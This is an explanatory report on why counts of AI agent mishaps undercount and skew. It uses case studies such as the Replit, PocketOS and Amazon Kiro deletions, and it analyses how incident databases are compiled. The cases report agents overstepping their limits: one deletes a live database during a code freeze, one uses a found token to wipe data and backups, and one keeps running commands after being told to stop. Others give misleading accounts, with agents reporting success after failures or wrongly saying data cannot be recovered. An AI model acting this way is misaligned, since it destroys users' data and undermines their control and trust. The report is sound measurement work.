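# Underreporting and ascertainment bias in counts of AI agent mishaps

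## What does a count of AI agent mishaps measure?

An AI agent is an AI system that writes text and also uses tools to act, such as by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Agents sometimes delete data, damage systems or enter places without permission, and nobody has a complete count of how often this happens. Partial counts come from users' posts, support tickets, news stories or the records that AI companies keep. Each count depends on how often agents go wrong, but also on how much people use them and which failures people notice.

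### An ordinary task that goes wrong

In July 2025 a product manager, Anuraag Gupta, asked Google's coding agent Gemini CLI to move his files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked. The case has its own entry in the AI Incident Database, *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*. Incident databases are public collections of reported AI failures, usually built from news articles and submissions. According to Gupta's analysis, which the database summarises, the Windows move command renames a file when the destination does not exist, so each file took the same new name and overwrote the one before it until only one remained. Gupta then looked for the new folder and could not find it.

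Google is the provider here, the company that develops or serves the model or the agent product. Gupta is the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the agent on its own systems. A run like his produces a log, or transcript, which is the stored record of instructions, tool calls, results and sometimes the model's reasoning. A full log of this run would contain Gupta's request, the failed folder command and every action that followed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, would also include in the log any outside material the agent took in, such as web pages, and the traffic through the software that connects the model to its tools. Many products separately send usage and event data, known as telemetry, to the provider or the deployer.

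A mishap is an event in which an agent's own action destroys, damages, exposes or enters something against the wishes of the people entitled to make decisions about it. The loss of Gupta's files counts as a mishap. If someone deletes a file by hand on a chatbot's bad advice, the event doesn't count, because the chatbot didn't delete the file itself.

Even in a clear case, counters must decide what counts as one mishap. Gupta lost many files in one run. The OECD's AI incident monitor has a single entry, *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), that covers both the deletion of user files and a separate security flaw. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, merges all reports of one event into one record, however many victims or files it involved. Yearly counts also need a date for each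 mishap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the European Commission distinguishes an incident's start, end and detection. A deletion in December that someone notices in March could be counted in either year.

### Three quantities in one number

Exposure is the amount of activity in which a mishap could have happened, such as agent runs, hours of use or miles driven. The mishap rate is the number of mishaps per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that a mishap which happened ends up in a given count. Together they give the count:

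reported count = exposure × mishap rate × reporting probability, or C = E × r × p

Suppose that agents complete 10 million runs in a year, that one run in 10,000 ends in a mishap, and that one mishap in 50 reaches a database. Then there were 1,000 mishaps, and the database holds 20 of them. The reporting probability depends on which count is used. The same deletion may have a fair chance of becoming a support ticket and almost no chance of becoming a news story. This calculation also assumes that every entry is a real mishap, entered once. False reports and duplicates raise the count and need a separate term.

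Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, make the same separation in words, and argue that raw counts from any source run the three quantities together. Comparing two years does not pull them apart. Dividing one year's count by the other's gives

C₂/C₁ = (E₂/E₁) × (r₂/r₁) × (p₂/p₁)

A count of reported AI agent mishaps depends on how much people use agents, how often agents have mishaps, and what share of those mishaps users report. If the count doubles, any one of these may have doubled, or use may have quadrupled while the mishap rate halved. The count alone can't distinguish between these explanations. A good measure of use accounts for the first factor, but still leaves the mishap rate and the reporting rate multiplied together.

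For robotaxis, a count of crashes can be converted into a rate because the distance driven can be estimated. US regulators require companies to report specified crashes of automated vehicles, and Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, an increase by a factor of 1.9. They estimated that the distance driven grew by a factor of 3.3, from about 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes per million miles therefore fell by about 42%, from about 9.4 to 5.4, even though the count rose. The calculation assumes that the probability of a crash being reported stayed constant, which is reasonable where the law obliges companies to report. The mileage, however, is pieced together from industry figures and company announcements.

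Both supports are weaker for AI agents. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that its agent Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, over six times the number in February. If nothing else had changed, reported Codex mishaps should also have risen about sixfold. If they had only tripled, the product of mishap rate and reporting probability would have halved, which could mean that agents had become safer or that users no longer bothered to post.

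The number of users is also a crude measure of exposure. OpenAI adds that people increasingly run several Codex tasks in parallel, and Anthropic reports that users of its agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. The definition of a user has also changed. In July, *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, pointed out that OpenAI's published figure now combined Codex with a second product, ChatGPT Work, and that the company had not said what "active" meant. By late August, the same site's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) was reporting about 20 million weekly users for OpenAI's coding and work agents. An unknown part of the growth since June comes from the wider definition.

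The probability that a mishap is reported also changes over time. Epidemiologists have the same problem with infections. Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, expect health services to find a larger share of cases in outbreak years, especially when media coverage is intense.

### Too few mishaps, or the wrong mix

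A count of mishaps can be wrong in its total or in its mix. Underreporting makes the total too low because some mishaps never reach the count. Ascertainment bias distorts the count because some kinds of mishap are more likely to be found and counted than others. Catalog of Bias' *Ascertainment bias* describes an analysis that found less Alzheimer's disease among heavier users of statins. A critic replied that a diagnosis requires contact with a doctor, and that statin use may be related to how often people see one. Similarly, a company that monitors its agents closely could look worse than a careless competitor because it finds more of its own mishaps.

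Underreporting can occur without ascertainment bias. If AI agents wiped 1,000 company databases and lost 1,000 single files, and a count included one in ten of each, it would contain 100 of each. The total would be a tenth of the true number, but the proportions would be correct.

A count can also have the right total but the wrong mix of failures. Suppose a provider's automatic check catches all 2,000 events, but staff examine only the 200 that came with a complaint. If 180 of those are wiped databases and 20 are lost files, the provider will conclude that nine mishaps in ten are wiped databases, and it could not detect this error from the total. Underreporting matters most when estimating how large the problem is, while ascertainment bias matters when deciding which failure to fix first.

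For AI agents, "underreporting" covers mishaps that go uncounted at any stage, but the medical literature uses the word more narrowly. Gibbons and colleagues call it "under-ascertainment" when infected people never seek care, and "underreporting" when patients seek care but their cases never reach the authorities.

### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a mishap must pass to enter a public incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and fit with the database's scope. In a less noticeable version of Gupta's accident, a developer might ask an agent to tidy a project in which two files have the same name. The agent moves both into the same folder, and one overwrites the other. It then reports that it has finished, and everything else is where it should be.

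A mishap can be counted only if somebody notices it. A developer may not need a lost file for months, if ever. Much larger mishaps can also go unnoticed. In *claude code ate my repo*, spikelab describes finding that 876 files had dropped out of version control, the system that tracks changes to code, leaving only 7. The files were still on the disk, and spikelab discovered the problem through an unfamiliar number in the editor's sidebar.

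A developer who notices that a file is missing must still connect the loss to the agent rather than to a colleague, a backup program or her own carelessness. This can be hard. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, Dmitry_Razumovskiy reported losing work in the code editor Cursor while an agent was running. The reply on Cursor's forum pointed to a probable bug in an internal operation of the editor, in which case the loss would not be an agent mishap. Users also blame agents wrongly. On 29 March 2026, in *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo*, mthwsjc_ wrote that Anthropic's agent was resetting a project every ten minutes. An update on the discussion site Hacker News shows that the person who had filed the bug report later traced the fault to a home-made tool. Mistakes in attribution can therefore add false cases to a count as well as leave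 out real ones.

Recording works unusually well for agents in one respect, because the software writes a log before anyone knows that something has gone wrong. But the log must also survive and contain the right facts. Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so the provider's copy may be gone by the time our developer looks for her file. A log that survives may still lack important details. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers a case in which the agent OpenClaw purged the emails of a safety director at Meta. If the agent did so through a shell command (a line of text passed straight to the operating system), the checks the paper proposes could flag the unapproved command but not the emails it deleted.

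Then the record has to reach someone who will report it. After FinDevAI complained on the Cursor forum in *Auto deleted files*, someone replied asking for a request number and transcript excerpts. FinDevAI had already cleaned up the mess and declined to provide them, saying, "I don't want to revisit the experience." A developer who can restore one file from a backup has even less reason to report the loss.

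Even if a user posts about a file she lost to an AI agent, an incident database may not record it. The two databases that Mengesha and colleagues examined, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, rely mainly on news articles, and a single lost file would not make the news.

The last filter is the database's definition of what belongs in it, which can change the total severalfold. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) started with 3,754 records, including duplicates, from two public repositories. Searching these for agents, then screening for actual failures that arose between an agent and the people around it, left 695. The definition matters as much within a single catalogue. Kumar and colleagues' catalogue has 487 records. The agent itself acted in 380 of them, and 124 of those also involved realized harm, meaning that a real party suffered a consequence, not just that someone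 showed a failure was possible. The developer's lost file would meet all of these definitions if it had reached a database.

### How small losses multiply

The reporting probability for a database is the product of the probabilities that a mishap passes each of the six filters, given that it passed the earlier ones. This product can be small even when most cases pass each filter. In an illustration by Gibbons and colleagues, 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms seek care, and 55% of those patients are counted in the official figures, so the figures include only about 30% of infections.

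Now let wiped databases and lost files be equally common, with 1,000 of each. A wiped database stops a business, and passes each filter with probability 0.9. A lost file passes each with probability 0.5. After six filters,

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53 and 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016

so about 531 wiped databases and 16 lost files remain. Wiped databases look some 34 times as common as lost files, although they are not more common at all. The count is too low by a factor of nearly four, and 97% of it consists of one kind of mishap. No filter did anything drastic: each favoured the wiped database by a factor of 1.8, and six such factors multiply to 34. The numbers are invented and real filters will differ from one another, but Mengesha and colleagues likewise expect the biases to compound, in favour of acute and dramatic harm and against the slow and subtle kind.

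### Two readings of the same cases

Before the March 2026 report about Claude Code turned out to be false, one Hacker News commenter suspected that it presented a "one off issue" as a general problem. Another replied that the same thing had happened to them "a few times". The same disagreement applies to public cases as a whole, which may be the small visible part of a large problem or rare events that publicity makes look common.

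A count of public cases is consistent with mishaps being either common or rare. Suppose that 10 million runs yield 100 public cases. If one mishap in 100 becomes public, there were 10,000 mishaps, or one per 1,000 runs. If every mishap becomes public, there were only 100, or one per 100,000 runs.

Low reporting rates are not unusual. Mengesha and colleagues cite research for the US Federal Trade Commission in which only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Software developers may report mishaps at a different rate, so the figure can't be applied to them directly. Availability bias can have the opposite effect, making mishaps seem more common than they are. Catalog of Bias describes it as using the information that comes most readily to hand instead of the most representative. For example, a single spectacular deletion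 can seem like many when a thousand people repost it.

What a count of AI agent mishaps measures may well depend on the kind of mishap. For example, the public may hear about nearly every wiped production database at a well-known company but almost no overwritten files. Determining whether a count reflects how often mishaps happen or how often people report them requires evidence that does not depend on anyone having complained.

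## How does a mishap become public through the people it affects?

Much of what the public knows about AI agent mishaps depends on someone complaining. Users who notice the damage and blame the agent may tell the provider's support desk, post on a public bug tracker (a list of software faults that anyone can read) or social media, or tell nobody. Journalists may then report on a public post.

Some mishaps get through these steps far more easily than others. Five cases reached the news in quite different ways in 2025 and 2026, and one was probably not an agent mishap.

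### A user who was already blogging

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. On 12 July 2025 he blogged about trying Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). So he already had an audience and was publishing a running account of his trial before Replit deleted his database.

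The technology site Tom's Hardware reported that on the ninth day of the trial, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database. He had told it not to change any code without permission. On 18 July he posted on X that Replit had gone rogue during a code freeze, when nobody may make changes. He also shared screenshots of messages in which the agent described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and blamed panic (quoted in SFist, 2025).

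Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July. His post, which NDTV reproduced, began "We saw Jason's post" and promised a refund and an investigation into what went wrong. Masad added that he had contacted Lemkin the moment he saw the complaint on Friday morning, as quoted in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. His wording suggests but doesn't prove that he learned of the deletion from X and not from Replit's own monitoring.

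The agent had told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually. Someone recording the case on 18 July would have listed the data as permanently lost.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's test environment. It hit a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database. Crane described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He wrote that the agent had found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to wipe the database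 and its backups with one command, in nine seconds.

Within ten minutes, Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X. In his long post on Saturday, he invited reporters to message him and asked other customers with similar experiences to get in touch. By the following Thursday, the post had more than 6.8 million views, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

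In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab confirmed that Railway's system had received a valid deletion request from an agent using a token it had found on the customer's machine. This is better evidence than most cases have, because Railway operated the system that carried out the command. However, Railway also had an interest in how the incident was explained, since Crane blamed Railway at least as much as he blamed Cursor.

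The two accounts differ on the damage. Crane wrote on Saturday that three months of reservations were gone. But Railway kept separate disaster backups off site, and Abdelwahab reported that the customer had all its data back. On Sunday, Crane told his followers that Cooper had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out, after a wait of more than 30 hours. A public complaint can evidently get help quickly, which gives people with large followings a reason to post besides warning others.

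### One Reddit post and 48,218 files

On 25 September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Anthropic's agent Claude Code had "allegedly" deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The evidence for this case is weaker because the source was a Reddit post that had already disappeared.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes how an agent deleted a developer's live files. The developer was building software to analyse historical data on stock options, and had asked the agent to apply fixes to copies of the files without touching the originals. Ten of eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project. The old copy contained 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the live files, and the agent followed them while clearing it out. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about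 7,300 were meant to be cleared. It also destroyed the file contents and history stored in Git, the developer's version-control system, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore the files.

The account is specific and technically plausible, and its figures are consistent, but it comes from one person, and readers of the articles can't check it against a log. The post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. According to a bot's summary of the discussion, the community harshly criticised the developer for ignoring basic good practice. Others who lose files through a similar oversight may see such replies and decide to keep quiet.

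### What helps a story spread

All three stories involve a loss that can be described in a headline, such as a whole database or tens of thousands of files gone in under two minutes. Such a loss can get coverage even if it matters little to anyone but the person affected. In July 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal web project. The database had 22 tables, including almost 130 entries about software tools, and the developer could recover most of the information. The Russian security press still covered the case. Antipov (2026) used the agent's own message as the headline, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame").

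Quotable apologies recur in this coverage. InternetUA took its headline from the agent's message to the developer, "I broke something". In August, the Tom's Hardware headline *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* also quoted the agent's reply, "Sorry, typo". When an agent overwrites a file and then reports success, journalists have no comparable quote to print.

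Users also help to produce these apologies. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and got a list of the rules it had broken. Lemkin had asked Replit's agent for an apology email even before the database disappeared. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, argues that such confessions are poor evidence because the right question will get a model to confess to almost anything. That is a sound objection to using a confession to explain a failure, and Replit's agent was wrong even about whether the data could be recovered. The objection matters less for whether the deletion happened, since Railway and Masad confirmed that separately.

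An existing audience also helps a victim publicize a mishap, but it isn't necessary. Lemkin and Crane had public profiles and companies behind them, while the developer who lost 48,218 files found readers in a Reddit forum about Claude. A widely read post can also draw attention to older cases. Crane listed several earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from a user who watched a dissertation and the computer's operating system disappear. Someone who first read about these cases in April 2026 could easily mistake them for a sudden increase in mishaps.

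Lemkin and Crane could also decide for themselves to go public. An employee would usually need permission, and a company that has lost its customers' data has good reasons to withhold that permission. A quick refund can also keep a customer quiet. Replit offered Lemkin a refund after he had posted. If the company had settled with him privately first, he might never have posted, and outsiders cannot know how often private settlements keep mishaps from becoming public.

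### An outage inside Amazon

Amazon provides an AI coding agent, Kiro, and also deploys it on its own systems. In mid-December 2025, a tool for tracking cloud spending at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, went down for 13 hours. The public learned of Kiro's part in the outage two months later from *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report that relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that the agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment.

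Amazon wrote an internal postmortem that, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, it never made public. The story therefore depended on insiders willing to talk to a newspaper. Some employees had a motive to talk. The Financial Times found staff who doubted the company's push for AI coding tools, which included a target for 80% of developers to use them every week. A smaller company with the same outage might not have had disgruntled staff or attracted a newspaper's interest.

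Amazon replied in a public statement that blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. It said one service in one of its 39 regions was briefly interrupted. The statement does not address the claim that Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, so the dispute is mostly about the cause, not whether an agent took part.

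The two explanations are compatible. If the insiders are right about what Kiro did, the outage counts as an agent mishap, even though a human error made it possible. The engineer's broader-than-expected permissions explain how an agent could do so much damage, but they don't change who carried out the deletion. The same is true of PocketOS, where the agent used a token with far more access than the work required.

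Amazon employees told the Financial Times that another of the company's AI tools had caused an earlier disruption. Amazon first said that this event had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. In these replies, Amazon disputed where the event happened but did not deny that it happened. Anyone who saw only the public statement would probably have left it out of a count.

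Internal records can change as well. In March 2026 CNBC and the Financial Times saw Amazon documents, prepared for a meeting about outages, that listed AI-assisted changes as one factor in a "trend of incidents". Fortune (2026) cites CNBC's finding that someone removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that AI was not the cause. "AI-assisted" could also cover code that an engineer wrote with a model's help and installed by hand, which would not count as an agent mishap.

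### Support tickets and bug trackers

Amazon says no customer contacted it about the 13-hour interruption in December, perhaps because few people need to see their cloud bill urgently. A count of customer complaints would therefore have missed it. Such a count is especially likely to miss mishaps inside a company, since the people who notice them can go straight to the engineers.

For outside customers, though, support tickets should capture many of the less dramatic cases. A user who wants a file restored or a charge refunded has a reason to write to the provider even if the story interests nobody else. Support staff can also ask for a request number and look up the log to check whether the agent was at fault. Some cases fail at this step, as FinDevAI's did on Cursor's forum.

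Tickets about one mishap can also end up at different companies. Crane's first public appeal went to Railway, which neither built the agent nor trained the model. Cursor and Anthropic may or may not have received complaints too. Adding up all three companies' tickets could count the deletion three times, while counting only Anthropic's could miss it.

Support requests are private, but anyone can read a public bug tracker or user forum. Crane found several of his earlier cases on Cursor's forum. He also describes a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor team member publicly acknowledged a critical bug in the feature that should have stopped the agent. A provider can therefore confirm a failure in a forum thread that few outsiders see.

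People who post on trackers tend to want a fix and need enough technical knowledge to describe the fault, so programmers are more likely to post than an office worker whose spreadsheet has vanished. Public discussion can also correct false reports, as it did with one about Claude Code in March 2026. To calculate a rate from either channel, someone would still have to separate destructive actions from ordinary faults, merge duplicates and divide by the number of runs. Providers are best placed to do this because they hold the tickets and know how many runs there were.

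Product changes can also be evidence of these complaints. In the July case, the agent gave Prisma's database tool the live database to use as a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that the tool wipes before use. On 30 July, Madden (2026) announced on Prisma's blog, in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, that the next version would have no shadow database and no reset command, because agents "keep wiping production databases". A company is unlikely to redesign its product over a single anecdote. But Madden was also promoting the new version, and introduced the problem by telling readers that they had probably seen the posts, so the announcement may be partly based on the same viral stories.

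### Reports that were wrong

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on the channel TV4 on 22 November. Unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. That morning *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), on the news site Omni, stated in its headline that an agent had deleted the season. The article itself attributed the claim to Aftonbladet's sources and noted that TV4 confirmed only a technical breakdown and knew nothing about AI being involved. By the afternoon Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) put the claim as a question in its headline.

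TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then blamed a human mistake and a failed backup, and said that no AI agent had acted independently. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this did not rule out AI. The following day Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, gave TV4's explanation under the headline but said in the article that an agent had deleted the season. On 19 October Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement.

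TV4 investigated its own programme, so its finding isn't independent. Still, a named executive and an investigation outweigh anonymous sources, so anyone counting mishaps carefully should leave the case out, or at least mark it as disputed. The story had much of what helps a real mishap spread, including a quotable line from the show's host, Ahmed Berhan, who told Aftonbladet that he had known AI would be the death of him. Estimates of the loss ranged from weeks of editing in Prada's article to a year's work in Landymore's, though the raw footage survived.

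Journalists also attribute real mishaps to the wrong company. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, when Anthropic supplied only the model. Leib described Cursor as Railway's code editor. A database that sorts mishaps by company could file the PocketOS deletion under Anthropic, Cursor or Railway, depending on which article its editors read. Reporters also make mistakes about what was lost. Prada wrote that PocketOS had lost its code, and NDTV made the same mistake about Replit in a headline, but both companies' incidents involved the loss of data.

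Victims can overstate their case without inventing anything. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab describes narrower tokens that a customer could have chosen, though he concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also complained that Cooper had not responded publicly, in the same post that quoted Cooper's public reply. Crane was writing during an emergency, and neither point gives reason to doubt that the deletion happened.

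False reports can distort a count even if users rarely make them, because people often lose data for other reasons, such as failed backups, faulty disks and their own mistakes. Suppose that agents cause 1,000 mishaps in a year and victims publicly report one in 50, which gives 20 true posts. If the same users also lose data 100,000 times in these other ways and publicly blame an agent for one in 10,000 of those losses, they add 10 false posts, so a third of the 30 posts are wrong.

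Waiting would remove some of these errors. PocketOS had its data back two days after the deletion, and the result of TV4's investigation came out five days after the first story. Someone who recorded both cases on the day the news broke, without updating them later, would list PocketOS's temporary data loss as permanent and count the TV4 case as an agent mishap when it probably never happened.

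## Which mishaps do incident databases over-represent, and which do they miss?

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor both rely mainly on the news, though people choose the entries in the first and language models choose those in the second. The Agent Incident Registry focuses on agents and includes a lot of security research.

### Entries that people choose

Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether it describes a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues found that the database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026 and had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors read about an incident by chance and then send in the article.

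*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents in the database in March 2025 and found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of articles each, while most submitters had contributed only one. The most prolific submitters were current or former editors. One of them said they stopped looking for articles about an incident when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

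One person's research can change the statistics. The database gained 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo. The editor, Daniel Atherton, writes in the *AI Incident Roundup* for those months (2026) that reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election prompted a deliberate search through older local coverage. Only 11 of the 148 went into the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. If Atherton had spent the same time searching Cursor's user forum, the database might have shown a rise in agent mishaps instead.

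Editorial rules also affect which mishaps a database includes. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, and harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience. The rules normally exclude routine outages, errors that never leave testing, and security demonstrations that harm nobody. Small losses can qualify, and a first-hand social media post can be enough if no better evidence exists.

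Whether an event counts as near harm depends on what prevented the damage. In the guide's example, the event counts if a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually doesn't if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. By the same logic, the database could include a case where a user kills an agent's program while it is deleting a folder, but would probably exclude one where a permission check blocked the same command.

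The editors record allegations without judging whether they are true. Under the guide, they should revise or remove a record when later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. A story like the one about TV4's reality show could therefore be added to the database and later removed.

### Entries that language models choose

The OECD's monitor starts from a commercial news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small language model then discards the groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The models then classify the individual articles, and each group takes the most common label among its articles. Another model writes a summary from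 three of the articles and compares it with the ten most similar entries already in the monitor to check whether they belong together. The OECD does not verify the entries.

Automation makes the OECD's monitor much larger. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in it, about ten times as many entries as in the AI Incident Database. By mid-September, it listed about 17,048 entries. One of the newest concerned a study in which agents developed their own shorthand inside a simulated environment. Quoting the total as a number of AI accidents would count events like this as accidents.

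Individual entries can also be hard to interpret. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a single entry covering break-ins at three organisations between April and July 2026. Its machine-written labels list the AI system's task as "event/anomaly detection", even though the models were breaking into other people's computers.

### Which cases get in

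Mengesha and colleagues expect incident databases to be most likely to include a case, such as a fatal robotaxi crash that a regulator investigates, if it is sudden, dramatic, new and obviously caused by AI, and if the victim is well resourced and complains in English. They expect cases that surface through lawsuits or academic surveys to have a moderate chance of inclusion, and slow, scattered harm to have the lowest. For example, a credit-scoring model might penalise certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country until the lender replaces it, without anyone having described the pattern.

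An agent could do similar damage by overwriting a few customer records each week at a small firm in Vietnam, perhaps without ever causing a single event that a journalist could report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) describes this problem in 1,331 incidents involving children, where slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a reportable event. All of those incidents were recorded through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, never through a child's own account. The lack of first-hand accounts is probably less of a problem for agent mishaps, because many of the victims are programmers who can post for themselves.

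Confidential cases are missing because, as Ezell and colleagues point out, the databases contain only what someone has made public or chosen to submit.

Large companies appear in incident databases more often than small ones, partly because more people use their products and partly because journalists write about them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent, but this doesn't show that OpenAI's products are unusually dangerous.

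Agents account for a small part of the AI Incident Database. MIT's tracker, which uses a language model to classify the database's records, attributes about half of reported incidents to systems that generate images, video or voices. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) put only 7 of the 109 incidents added between February and April 2026 in the group for agents and operational software. They include the PocketOS deletion and the Amazon outage, as might be expected, but also a case in which Anthropic's Claude Cowork allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop, and one in which an agent completed a programming exercise intended for a new volunteer.

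*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. A newspaper is less likely to report the hundredth deleted database than the first, even if the loss to the owner is just as great.

Two databases that rely on similar news can still contain different cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public database. AIAAIC had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the AI Incident Database had 16, but only six appeared in both, so neither had more than two thirds of the 30 distinct incidents. Titles are a crude test, since one editor may write "agent" where another writes "coding assistant".

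Searches can also miss agent cases that are already in a database. After collecting 695 failures from the two repositories, the same study checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records its search had passed over and found 23 more that qualified. If that proportion holds for all 2,775, the search missed about 230 cases, roughly a quarter of the relevant ones.

### One event, several entries

Databases can also count the same mishap more than once. The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Coverage often lasts longer. ABC News was still reporting on PocketOS six days after the deletion, and lawsuits or investigations can bring a mishap back into the news months later. The comparison with similar entries should catch some of these duplicates.

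Mengesha and colleagues found how many cases the monitor can miss when they searched it for US cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Counting entries would have shown a nearly tenfold increase on the basis of four cases. None of these was an agent mishap, but agent mishaps go through the same sorting process.

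The same search of the AI Incident Database found 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Six of the 12 were individual cases, three were safety tests, and three described a wider pattern. Counting was difficult here because one entry could represent a great many events. Two of the wider-pattern entries raised the estimated number of harmful conversations in 2025 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

The database's editors try to prevent duplicates. Under their guide, they add a lawsuit or a regulator's response to the existing incident instead of creating a new one. However, they may keep one record for a coordinated campaign and another for a notable event within it, so records can overlap deliberately.

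### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry has stricter rules about duplicates and evidence. For the 5 September 2026 version, Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, academic papers, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. Each record needs a working source and a supporting quotation. The team excluded another 52 leads from the statistics because it could not retrieve a source for them.

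The registry records how each event came to light and whether it involved realized harm:

| How the event came to light | Records | Realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the field | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Security flaw disclosed to get it fixed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Realized harm appears in 38% of the records, but this percentage depends almost entirely on the mix of sources. Of the 285 records from security disclosures and research demonstrations, only 5 involve realized harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records from field attacks and safety failures. If security researchers published twice as many flaws next year, the share of records with realized harm would fall even if agents did as much damage as before.

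The total also covers events that aren't agent mishaps, such as attacks on an AI system and cases in which a person acted on its output. Kumar and colleagues therefore concentrate on 336 records in which a generative AI system acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. Although the catalogue covers almost five years, only 34 of the 81 were safety failures without an attacker, the kind of accident that Gupta and Crane suffered.

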